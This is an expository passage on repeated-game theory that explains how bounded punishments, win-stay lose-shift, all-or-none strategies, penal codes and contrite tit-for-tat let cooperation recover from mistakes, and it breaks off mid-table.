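# Cooperative equilibria that recover from mistakes: bounded punishment and return to cooperation in repeated games

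## When is cooperation an equilibrium, and why can one mistake end it?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision many times and can base each choice on what happened before. Repetition gives self-interested players a reason to cooperate, since anyone who exploits a partner today risks losing that partner's cooperation tomorrow. The simplest response to exploitation is never to cooperate again, but people and machines make mistakes, and under this response a single mistake permanently ends the cooperation that the threat was meant to protect. A strategy with bounded punishment responds to a departure, deliberate or accidental, by retaliating for a limited time and then returning to cooperation. Such strategies are hard to design because the players must want to follow them at every point, including during a punishment set off by accident.

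### The game and its repetition

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each earns points that depend on both choices. With the payoffs that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use, a player's points are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
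|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| The player defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that mutual cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from cooperating.

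Now suppose the same two players meet round after round. They compare streams of payoffs using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future payoffs count. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point two rounds ahead is worth δ², and so on. A steady 3 points per round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 at δ = 0.9. Multiplying any such total by 1 − δ gives the average per round. *Chapter 14*, a set of Northwestern University lecture notes on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, derives δ from an interest rate or from impatience. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) treats it as the probability that another round takes place, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten at δ = 0.9 and two at δ = 1/2.

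If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, they defect in every round. They defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that an uncertain ending does not by itself prevent this. If the game ends at an unknown date before a fixed limit, the maximum time remaining still shrinks to zero. If it instead ends with the same small probability after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same after a thousand rounds as at the start.

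The history is the record of both players' moves so far. A strategy assigns a move to every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. Rasmusen puts the number of strategies at over two billion per player for only five rounds. Most of the strategies that people study can be drawn as machines with a few states. Each state specifies a move, and the moves made in that state determine the next one. Always-defect has a single state. Grim trigger has two. It starts in a cooperating state, switches to a punishing state after any defection, and stays there. Tit-for-tat, which also has two states, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

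El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, write such machines as four digits, with 1 for C and 0 for D. The digits give the player's move after earning R, S, T or P in the previous round, in that order. Tit-for-tat is 1,0,1,0 and grim trigger is 1,0,0,0, two of the sixteen possible rules.

### Threats worth carrying out

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can earn more by switching strategies while the other player's strategy stays fixed. Payoffs depend only on the moves the players actually make, so a pair can pass this test even if it includes a threat that would be foolish to carry out, as long as that threat is never triggered.

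A chain store is alone in a town, and a rival is thinking of opening there. The store earns 10 while it is alone, 4 if it shares the market peacefully and 1 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 0 by staying away and 4 in peace, and loses 2 in a price war. "Fight any rival" and "stay away" form a Nash equilibrium, because the rival avoids a loss and the store keeps its 10 without having to fight. But if the rival did open, the store would earn more by sharing the market than by fighting, so it would not fight. A rival who can work this out will enter. Rasmusen extends the example to 20 markets. In the last market, the store has no later entrants to scare off, so it would not fight. It then has no reason to fight in the nineteenth, since doing so would not deter entry in the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

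A subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every history onward, including histories that play would never reach. Checking this directly is impractical in a repeated game, which has infinitely many histories and infinitely many ways to depart after each. The one-shot deviation principle simplifies the check. As stated in *Game Theory, Spring 2024* (Larionov, 2024), a pair of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player, after any history, gains by departing for a single move and then returning to the strategy.

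If a departure from the strategy is profitable, then some departure of finite length is profitable too, because discounting makes payoffs in the distant future negligible. The last move at which this finite departure differs from the strategy is either a profitable one-shot deviation or a move the player can drop without loss, which makes the departure one step shorter. Repeating the argument always ends at a single profitable move. For a strategy with a few states, the principle therefore lets us check a few inequalities instead of infinitely many departures.

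### Grim trigger

Suppose both players use grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. Cooperating earns 3 points in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

In symbols, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the one-time gain from exploiting a cooperator, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. In the punishing state, both players defect forever, so a player who cooperates for one round gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change later play. Grim trigger therefore passes the test after every history when δ is at least 1/2.

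The threshold depends on the payoffs, and players are usually patient enough to meet it. Larionov's example, with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, requires only δ ≥ 1/4. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which applies the theory to people playing with AI partners, the threshold is 0.35 and the actual discount factor is 0.8.

*Chapter 14* first defines grim trigger so that each player reacts only to the other player's defections. This version is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfect. Suppose Ann defects against Bob, who will then defect in every later round. Bob has not yet defected, so Ann's strategy prescribes cooperation in the next round, which earns her 0 when defecting would earn 1. *Chapter 14* fixes this by having a defection by either player move both into the punishing state, so Ann also defects after her own defection.

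Threats of this kind can also support outcomes other than permanent cooperation. For the prisoner's dilemma, the folk theorem states that if δ is close enough to 1, then for every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than mutual defection does, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces that pair. Mutual defection in every round is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any δ.

The theorem shows which payoffs are possible but doesn't specify how the strategies that support them behave when something goes wrong. In the textbook argument for it, which *Test-then-Punish* (2026) sketches, a deviator's opponents switch to a punishing action forever.

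### Deliberate deviations, trembles and perception errors

The calculations so far concern players who defect deliberately because they expect to gain. In equilibrium they would not gain, so nobody defects and the punishment is never carried out. Its length therefore doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Within this model, an endless punishment is at least as good as a short one, and it can deter players too impatient for a short one to deter.

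Trembles, or implementation errors, upset that reasoning. In each round, each player has a small probability ε of playing the opposite of the move they intended, and both players see the move actually played. Threats cannot deter trembles, so with ε at 1 percent, two cooperating players will go about 50 rounds on average before one of them defects by mistake, and then they must go through whatever punishment their strategies prescribe.

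A perception error occurs when a player makes the intended move but the other player sees it wrongly. Unlike a tremble, it leaves the players disagreeing about the history, so each may punish the other without the other seeing a reason. El Seidy and colleagues show that the two kinds of error can change play in different ways. An always-defect player who trembles cooperates with probability ε, but one who misperceives moves behaves exactly as before, because the rule doesn't depend on the other player's move. For tit-for-tat, both kinds of error have the same effect, changing its cooperation probabilities from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε. Trembles are the simpler case, and they can disrupt cooperation on their own.

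### One tremble, followed through

Let Ann and Bob cooperate for two rounds, and let Ann's hand slip in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger: Ann | C | C | **D** | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger: Bob | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat: Ann | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat: Bob | C | C | C | D | C | D |

Under grim trigger, both players defect forever from round 4. At δ = 0.9, Ann's discounted payoff from the round of the slip onward is 14 points instead of 30. Bob, who did nothing wrong, gets 9.

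Under tit-for-tat, in round 4 Bob copies Ann's defection from round 3, while Ann copies Bob's cooperation. They then swap roles every round, a pattern Boerlijst and colleagues call a vendetta. Each player earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, and nothing in the strategies themselves will stop it.

Only another tremble can change this, and in a long game more trembles will come. The usual way to measure their effect is to drop discounting, take the average payoff per round over endless play at a fixed ε, and only then let ε shrink towards 0. The order matters because both strategies earn 3 points a round if ε is exactly 0, but if ε is even slightly positive, mistakes keep happening throughout endless play and the average payoff can be very different.

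For grim trigger the limit is 1, because a tremble eventually occurs, all later play is mutual defection, and the cooperative rounds before it don't affect an infinite-horizon average. Under the one-round-memory version, 1,0,0,0, cooperation can resume if both players tremble into it in the same round. This has a chance of ε² per round, while cooperation breaks down with a chance of about 2ε, so the pair cooperates only about ε/2 of the time, a share that goes to zero with ε.

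*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) derives a limiting average payoff of (T + R + P + S)/4 per round for two tit-for-tat players in the infinitely repeated game with errors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 2.25. Between errors, the two players are always cooperating together, defecting together or alternating. A single error during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts an alternation. During an alternation, an error by the player who was about to defect restores cooperation, and an equally likely error by the player who was about to cooperate leads to mutual defection. Over time the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, where each player averages 2.5, so the overall average is 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 + 2.5 × 1/2 = 2.25. Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin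 would do as well, a comparison P. Molander made in a 1985 article, according to the blog post *tit for tat dark side*.

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, call a strategy efficient if two players who both use it earn close to the mutual-cooperation payoff R per round as the error rate goes to 0. This requires the players to return to cooperation much faster than new errors arrive. Always-cooperate is efficient, and so is win-stay lose-shift (cooperate exactly when both players made the same move last round), which returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are not efficient.

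Strategies that earn high payoffs despite errors need not be stable against rival strategies. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports total payoffs per game when the players move in turn and make errors at a fixed rate. Two always-cooperate players earn 190.0, two tit-for-tat players 104.5 and two grim-trigger players 28.1. Of the 26 pure strategies compared, only grim trigger and always-defect are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that any switch lowers the player's payoff. Always-cooperate is not an equilibrium, because a defector earns 280.0 against it.

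### Why tit-for-tat's threat is not credible

Tit-for-tat has another fault, even if nobody makes mistakes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is a Nash equilibrium whenever δ ≥ 2/3, but the retaliation that sustains cooperation is not worth carrying out. This is easy to check with the one-shot deviation principle, because when both players use tit-for-tat, their future play depends only on what each did in the last round, which leaves four cases.

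| Last round (own move, other's move) | Following tit-for-tat leads to | Departing once leads to | Following is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | cooperation for ever: R/(1 − δ) | alternation, starting with T: (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 |
| C, D | alternation, starting with T: (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) | cooperation for ever: R/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 |
| D, C | alternation, starting with S: (S + δT)/(1 − δ²) | defection for ever: P/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 |
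| D, D | defection for ever: P/(1 − δ) | alternation, starting with S: (S + δT)/(1 − δ²) | δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 |

The top two rows compare the same two futures but require opposite preferences between them, so both can hold only if the player is indifferent, which happens at δ = 2/3. The bottom two rows both hold only at δ = 1/4, so no discount factor satisfies all four.

At δ = 0.9, a player who has just been exploited does better by forgiving than by retaliating. Retaliation starts an alternation worth about 26.3 points, while returning to cooperation is worth 30. A partner who knows this has no retaliation to fear, so the threat no longer deters exploitation. Rasmusen also identifies the refusal to punish as the profitable deviation.

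The two critical values of δ coincide only when T + S = R + P. This is true of the donation game, in which each player can give up c to give the other a larger benefit b, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both values are then c/b, so tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at δ = c/b. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating now means giving up c to receive b in the next round, which is worth δb today. If δb is larger than c, a player does best to cooperate always, even right after the other player defects, and if δb is smaller, to defect always. Only when δb = c is a player willing to do whatever tit-for-tat prescribes, and the player is then equally willing to do anything else. *Chapter 14* uses payoffs of this type (3, 2, 1 and 0) and finds that tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2.

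Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the exact payoffs that tit-for-tat needs, and called the resulting equilibrium "in a sense, accidental". They also showed that other reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's moves and ignore the player's own, have the same fault. If Bob's strategy is reactive, he treats Ann the same way whether he cooperated or defected in the last round, so Ann's best possible future must be worth the same to her in both cases. For any cooperative arrangement, that happens only at isolated values of δ.

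Consider any pair of non-random strategies in which at least one player's strategy is reactive. If the pair remains subgame perfect as the other player's discount factor varies over even a tiny interval, both players defect in every round.

A credible punishment must therefore depend on what both players did, as it does in the repaired version of grim trigger. Grim trigger is also far harsher than deterrence requires. At δ = 0.9, a defection gains a player 2 points, while the endless punishment takes away 2 points in every later round, a loss with a present value of 18. A loss slightly above 2 would be enough. The design problem is to shrink the punishment towards that size, so that play returns to mutual cooperation within a fixed number of rounds, while keeping it strong enough to deter. At every step, both the player who made the mistake and the player who suffered from it must do at least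 as well by carrying out the punishment as by deviating.

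## How long must mutual punishment last?

The simplest way to soften grim trigger is to limit how long its punishment lasts. After either player deviates, both defect for a fixed number of rounds, K, and then cooperate again. A longer punishment can deter less patient players, but it also increases the payoff lost to each tremble. The best K is therefore the smallest one that still deters deviation.

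### The length condition

Suppose both players follow this rule and have been cooperating. A player who defects once and then goes back to the rule earns T in that round, P in each of the K punishment rounds, and R from then on. A player who keeps cooperating earns R throughout. The two streams of payoffs are identical once the punishment is over, so only the first K + 1 rounds matter. Cooperating is at least as good when

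T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^K).

The left side is a defector's immediate gain, and the right side is the present value of the payoffs lost during punishment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δ^K ≥ 1.

One round of punishment meets this condition only at δ = 1, so it fails to deter anyone who discounts the future at all. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.618, the solution of δ + δ² = 1, and three rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.544. As K grows, the threshold falls towards 1/2, the value for grim trigger. A third round lowers the threshold by 0.074, but extending the punishment from three rounds to forever lowers it by only another 0.044, because a player with δ near 1/2 gives little weight to rounds that far ahead.

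At δ = 0.9, a player gains 2 points by defecting and loses 1.8 points from one round of punishment, so one round is not quite enough to deter defection. Two rounds raise the loss to 3.42 points, which is more than enough.

The required length depends on the payoffs, and one round is enough whenever δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). In Larionov's example, where T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1, defecting gains a player 1 point and each punishment round lowers the player's payoff by 3, so one round deters any player with δ of at least 1/3.

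### Carrying out the punishment

The one-shot deviation principle also requires a check in every punishment round. Mutual defection is the equilibrium of the one-round game, so, as under grim trigger, a player who cooperates during the punishment loses a point and does not bring cooperation back any sooner. Both players therefore prefer to defect at any δ. Under tit-for-tat, by contrast, the victim of a defection could restore cooperation alone by forgiving, so the threat to retaliate was not credible.

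The rule must also specify what happens if someone cooperates during the punishment, by accident or on purpose. A fixed clock still ends the punishment on schedule, while a restart rule starts the count over. Suppose K = 2, Ann defects by mistake in round 3, and she cooperates by mistake in round 4. Both players cooperate again in round 6 under the fixed clock, but under the restart rule they defect in rounds 5 and 6 and cooperate again in round 7.

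The fixed clock and the restart rule are subgame perfect under the same length condition. The restart rule lowers the payoff from a stray cooperation during punishment, but that was already unprofitable, so the extra threat is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma. It also makes long punishments last longer when players tremble. With a tremble probability ε of 1 percent and K = 2, the players intend to cooperate in about 96 percent of rounds under either version. With K = 50, they do so in about 50 percent of rounds under the fixed clock and 37 percent under the restart rule, because a tremble is likely during a long punishment and the restart rule then starts the punishment over.

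The restart rule needs less memory, however. Suppose K = 2, only one player defected two rounds ago, and both defected in the last round. If the earlier round was the original offence, one punishment round remains. If it was the first punishment round and one player cooperated by mistake, punishment is already over under a fixed clock. Players on a fixed clock therefore need a counter or a longer memory to tell the two cases apart. Under the restart rule, they defect for one more round in both cases, and they only need to remember the last K rounds.

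### What each tremble costs

One of the two players defects by mistake in about 2ε of the cooperative rounds. In such a round, one player earns T and the other S, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Each of the next K rounds then pays P instead of R. The average loss per round is therefore about

2ε[(R − (T + S)/2) + K(R − P)].

With ε = 0.01 and K = 2, this cost is 0.02 × (0.5 + 4) = 0.09, which leaves an average payoff of about 2.91. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derive an exact formula for the restart rule that also accounts for trembles during the punishment. Their formula gives 2.913. The table compares the cost of each punishment length with its deterrent effect.

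| Punishment length K | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation | Cost to a defector at δ = 0.9 | Average payoff at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 3.42 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 4.88 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 11.72 | 2.63 |
| Endless | 0.500 | 18.00 | 1.03 |

For any fixed K, the loss shrinks in proportion to ε, so every bounded length is efficient in the sense that Yi and colleagues use. Tit-for-tat stays at 2.25 however rare the trembles become. But length matters a good deal at a given error rate. Zhang and colleagues ran evolutionary contests between punishments of different lengths. Intermediate lengths became most common, and long ones did poorly because players who use them take a long time to return to cooperation with each other.

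Zhang and colleagues suggest adding tolerance: a player who has seen t matching rounds in a row since cooperation resumed overlooks the next single defection, but then needs another t matching rounds before overlooking a second one. Two such players lose less to trembles and, in the simulations, beat classic strategies with a one-round memory. However, those strategies remember too little to time a defection for when it will be overlooked. A player who waits for t matching rounds and then defects on purpose gains 2 points and goes unpunished. The only downside is a period without protection against the next tremble, which matters little when trembles are rare. The tolerant rule therefore gives up the equilibrium property that the length condition was meant to secure.

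### One round: win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, is mutual punishment with K = 1. The name comes from an equivalent form of the rule, in which a player repeats their last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. If Ann defects by mistake in round 3, play continues as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | **D** | D | C | C |
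| Bob | C | C | C | D | C | C |

Ann earned 5 in round 3, so she defects again. Bob earned 0, so he switches to defection. Both earn 1 in round 4, so both switch back to cooperation.

At δ = 0.9, Ann's payoff from round 3 onward is 30.2 points, slightly more than the 30 she would have earned without the mistake. The punishment is therefore too weak, because Ann would gain 0.2 points by making the same move deliberately.

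An opponent who always defects can exploit the weakness repeatedly. The win-stay lose-shift player cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 1, treats that 1 as a loss, and switches back to cooperation. The defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any discounting makes defection the better choice. The win-stay lose-shift player averages 0.5. With K = 2, the defector earns 5 only every third round, and its average falls to 7/3.

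Win-stay lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by mistake, the cooperator does not react, so the player earns a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, count this as an advantage. Their evolutionary simulations favoured the strategy because unconditional cooperators could not spread among its users and so make the population easier for defectors to invade. Imhof and colleagues had win-stay lose-shift compete with always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat in a finite population with errors. They found that selection favours win-stay lose-shift when the benefit of cooperation is above a critical value and always-defect when it is below.

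### All-or-none strategies

*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) extends win-stay lose-shift to longer punishments and larger groups. Its all-or-none strategy of length k cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or nobody did. For two players, this is the restart rule with K = k.

They reach this strategy by asking what any good cooperative strategy should do, and they settle on three requirements:

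- **Mutual cooperation.** Players who have been cooperating with each other continue to do so.
- **Error correction.** After any history, a group that uses the strategy needs at most k + 1 rounds to re-establish mutual cooperation.
- **Retaliation.** A player who cooperated while someone else defected then defects for at least k rounds.

For two players who remember one round, these requirements leave only win-stay lose-shift. Mutual cooperation requires a player to cooperate after both cooperated, and retaliation requires a player who was exploited to defect. If the exploiter then cooperated, the two would swap roles every round, as tit-for-tat players do, and never correct the error. The exploiter must therefore defect too, and both must cooperate after the resulting mutual defection to recover. For longer memories and larger groups, Hilbe and colleagues prove that any strategy that meets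 the requirements is equivalent to all-or-none of length k, meaning that it makes the same moves after every history that can keep recurring when errors are vanishingly rare.

Retaliation can keep unconditional cooperators from spreading as well as deter defectors. A strategy that always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives each defection with probability 1/(k + 1) punishes an always-defect player for k rounds on average. It resists always-defect under the same payoff condition as all-or-none. But unconditional cooperators can spread among players who use it, and defectors can then invade.

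Without discounting, all-or-none is subgame perfect when k is at least the gain from defecting alone divided by the loss per round when everyone defects. For two players, the condition is k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is the length condition with δ set to 1. In the donation game, it becomes b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k. One round of punishment requires the benefit to be at least twice the cost, two rounds require at least 1.5 times the cost, and three rounds about 1.33 times. Longer punishment can therefore sustain cooperation when the benefit is only slightly greater than the cost.

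The same arithmetic works if players punish with some other move. In a public goods game, each of n players can pay c into a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally. All-or-none with k = 1 is an equilibrium when r ≥ 2n/(n + 1), or 1.5 for three players. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, let players opt out of a round for a fixed payoff between those from universal defection and universal cooperation. The best strategies they found answer a defection with a sequence of opting out and defecting, then return to cooperation. The players remember only one round, but the punishment can last two because they can work out from their last move which stage they have reached. If the payoff from opting out is low enough, the threshold for three players falls to about 1.29.

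#### The search through two-round memories

All-or-none strategies satisfy requirements that Hilbe and colleagues chose, so other cooperative equilibria might exist. A player who remembers two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can face 16 histories, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strategies that do not randomise. Hilbe and colleagues computed the payoffs of all of them in the donation game at ε = 0.01 and looked for strict equilibria among them.

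For benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, they found 11 equilibria in which the players cooperate. Four are equivalent to all-or-none of length 2, and four are equivalent to win-stay lose-shift. The other three are versions of win-stay lose-shift that wait a round before punishing. All 11 return to mutual cooperation after at most two rounds of punishment.

The computed thresholds are slightly higher than the theoretical ones for error-free play. Two-round punishment needs b/c above 1.526 instead of 1.5, and one-round punishment, which is equivalent to win-stay lose-shift, needs b/c above 2.041 instead of 2. Two-round punishment works at a lower b/c, but its users cooperate with each other in about 95 percent of rounds, against 97 percent for one-round punishment.

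Besides cooperative equilibria, the search found 15 equilibria of mutual defection, including always-defect and grim trigger, and eight in which the players switch back and forth between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In another group, play has two self-sustaining states, such as mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and moves between them only after particular sequences of errors.

A search limited to two-round memories still accounts for opponents with longer ones, because against an opponent who remembers n rounds, some strategy that also remembers n rounds is always a best response (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2025). Levínský and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2020, including that this best response need not randomise, as described in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026). A strategy that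 holds up against every rival in the two-round set therefore holds up against rivals of any complexity. The search cannot, however, find equilibria that themselves need more memory, such as all-or-none of length 3, which works at benefit-to-cost ratios between 1.33 and 1.5, where every cooperative strategy in the two-round set fails.

#### Do these strategies evolve?

An equilibrium strategy will not necessarily become common, so Hilbe and colleagues also simulated evolution. Each run used ε = 0.001 and started with a population of 100 players who all defected. It then introduced 10 million new strategies one at a time, each with a random probability of cooperating after each history it could remember. Each new strategy either took over the population or died out, with odds that depended on its payoffs.

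When players remembered one round, cooperation rose gradually and became substantial only once b/c exceeded 2. When they remembered two, it rose sharply from b/c = 1.5, where two-round punishment becomes an equilibrium. At b/c = 3, where win-stay lose-shift is also stable, the strategies that lasted longest among two-round players still resembled two-round punishment more than win-stay lose-shift. When players remembered how often each of them had cooperated but not when, extending their memory did not increase cooperation by much. Remembering the order of moves seems to help players coordinate again after an error.

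Returning to cooperation also requires the players to agree on k. Suppose Ann punishes for one round and Bob for two. After a single mistake, both defect. Ann then cooperates while Bob is still punishing, which restarts his count, so Bob exploits her every second round. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) reports that all-or-none players cooperate only with partners who use the same memory length. It proposes a strategy that tracks how consistently the two players' moves have matched over the whole game, and finds that players who use it cooperate even when their thresholds differ. The length condition does not address this problem because it assumes that both players know the rule.

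### Harsher and shorter punishments

Mutual defection is a convenient punishment because defecting is already each player's best choice in a single round. In other games, players can threaten something worse than the one-round equilibrium, so the punishment can be shorter.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, describes a strategy profile as an initial path of play and punishment paths that begin after any deviation, including a deviation from a punishment already under way. In a simple penal code, each player has one punishment path, which restarts whenever that player deviates. An optimal penal code gives each deviator the lowest payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium allows.

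Deterrence depends only on the deviator's expected payoff after deviating, so if some credible punishment can sustain an outcome, the harshest credible one can too. This is why, as Fudenberg and Maskin put it, a highly restricted set of strategies is enough to sustain any perfect equilibrium outcome. The result depends on players moving simultaneously in each round. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White) gives examples of sequential-move games in which the punishment must depend on what the deviator did as well as on who deviated.

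Abreu's *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986) applies the idea to firms that collude to keep prices high. In its optimal symmetric punishment, which economists call stick-and-carrot, every firm overproduces for one period, which hurts them all, and then they return to the most profitable level of collusion that the punishment can sustain.

*Application*, a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, sets out the conditions for such a punishment. In one example, two firms have no production costs, and the market price is 1 minus their total output but cannot fall below zero. If each produces 1/4, each earns 1/8 per period. A firm that produces 3/8 while the other keeps to 1/4 earns 9/64. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, so returning to it is only a mild punishment. Even if that punishment never ends, it sustains the cartel only when the discount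 factor δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. If both firms instead produce 1 for a single period, the price is zero and neither earns anything. One such period, followed by a return to the cartel, is enough at any δ of at least 1/8, so it also deters firms with δ between 1/8 and 9/17, which the endless punishment cannot.

When production has a cost, flooding the market loses money, and a firm would rather produce nothing that period. It takes part because refusing brings another period of flooding and delays the return of cartel profits. This restart rule is essential here, although it added nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The MIT chapter also considers price wars that last several periods and start over after any deviation. If the firms set either the length of the war or the severity of a single flooded period so that a deviator expects zero total profit from then on, both designs sustain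 the cartel under the same condition, so a more severe punishment can replace a longer one.

The payoff a player can guarantee itself limits how severe a punishment can be. A firm can always produce nothing and earn zero, so no credible punishment can push its total payoff below zero. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) explains that when firms are patient enough, the symmetric stick-and-carrot punishment reduces a deviator's total payoff to zero. When firms are less patient, it leaves the deviator with a positive payoff. Punishments that treat the firms differently can then be harsher, but they are much more complicated.

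In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects earns at least 1 in every round, whatever the other player does. Endless mutual defection gives each player exactly 1 per round, so grim trigger is the harshest credible punishment, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain permanent cooperation when δ is below 1/2. No single round can punish both players more harshly, because mutual defection is the only pair of moves that leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation does. A player earns less than 1 only by cooperating while the other defects, and the other player then earns 5.

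## Should both players be punished, or only the one who deviated?

Mutual punishment hurts the victim of a defection as much as the offender, so a mistake lowers both players' payoffs, and they may not go through with the punishment. Suppose Ann defects by accident in round 3, and the rule prescribes two rounds of mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, each player gets 26.2 points from round 4 onward by following the rule, but 30 if they return to cooperation at once. Ann can propose that they overlook the slip "just this once" (Farrell and Maskin 1989, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*), and Bob gains 3.8 points by agreeing. But if Ann expects Bob to agree, she can defect on purpose and keep the extra 2 points.

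Subgame perfection does not rule out this problem, because it only tests for deviations by one player, and ending a mutual punishment early takes both. Trembles make the offer harder to refuse, because Bob has good reason to believe that Ann defected by accident.

### Agreements that survive renegotiation

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) turned the objection into a test. A continuation of an equilibrium is the play it prescribes from some history onward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations gives both players more than another. Players who found permanent cooperation credible in round 1 have no reason to find it less credible in round 4 because one of them defected in between.

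Every cooperative equilibrium with mutual punishment fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma, however long the punishment lasts, because during the punishment both players would rather return to cooperation. Defecting in every round passes because it has only one continuation. Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no other outcome would pass. Eric van Damme's reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (discussion paper 1986, published 1989), refuted him by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each more than mutual defection does, using punishments that benefit the player who carries them out.

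After a defection, the offender does penance by cooperating while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim earns 5 points during the penance instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, and therefore has no incentive to end it early.

Not everyone accepts the test. Farrell and Maskin describe several rival definitions of renegotiation-proofness, which differ over how much force the original agreement keeps after the players set it aside. In Geir Asheim's version, either player can insist on returning to it at any time. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to skip Ann's punishment. Bob can then defect against her and invoke the original agreement, under which both departed from the plan at the same moment and neither owes a penalty. Ann foresees this and turns the offer down, so the mutual punishment stands. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later paper, models the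 renegotiation itself and finds that renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist. The objection also applies only if the players can talk, or at least coordinate on a fresh start. If they can't, mutual punishment still hurts both players, but it is not open to this criticism.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

The simplest strategy with a penance is contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to Robert Sugden's 1986 book on rights, cooperation and welfare. Each player is in either good or bad standing, and both start in good standing.

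- Cooperating always puts a player in good standing.
- Defecting puts a player in bad standing, unless the player was in good standing and the other was not. In that case the defection was justified, and the player's standing stays good.
- A contrite player cooperates, except when in good standing and facing a player in bad standing.

If Ann's hand slips in round 3, play continues as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
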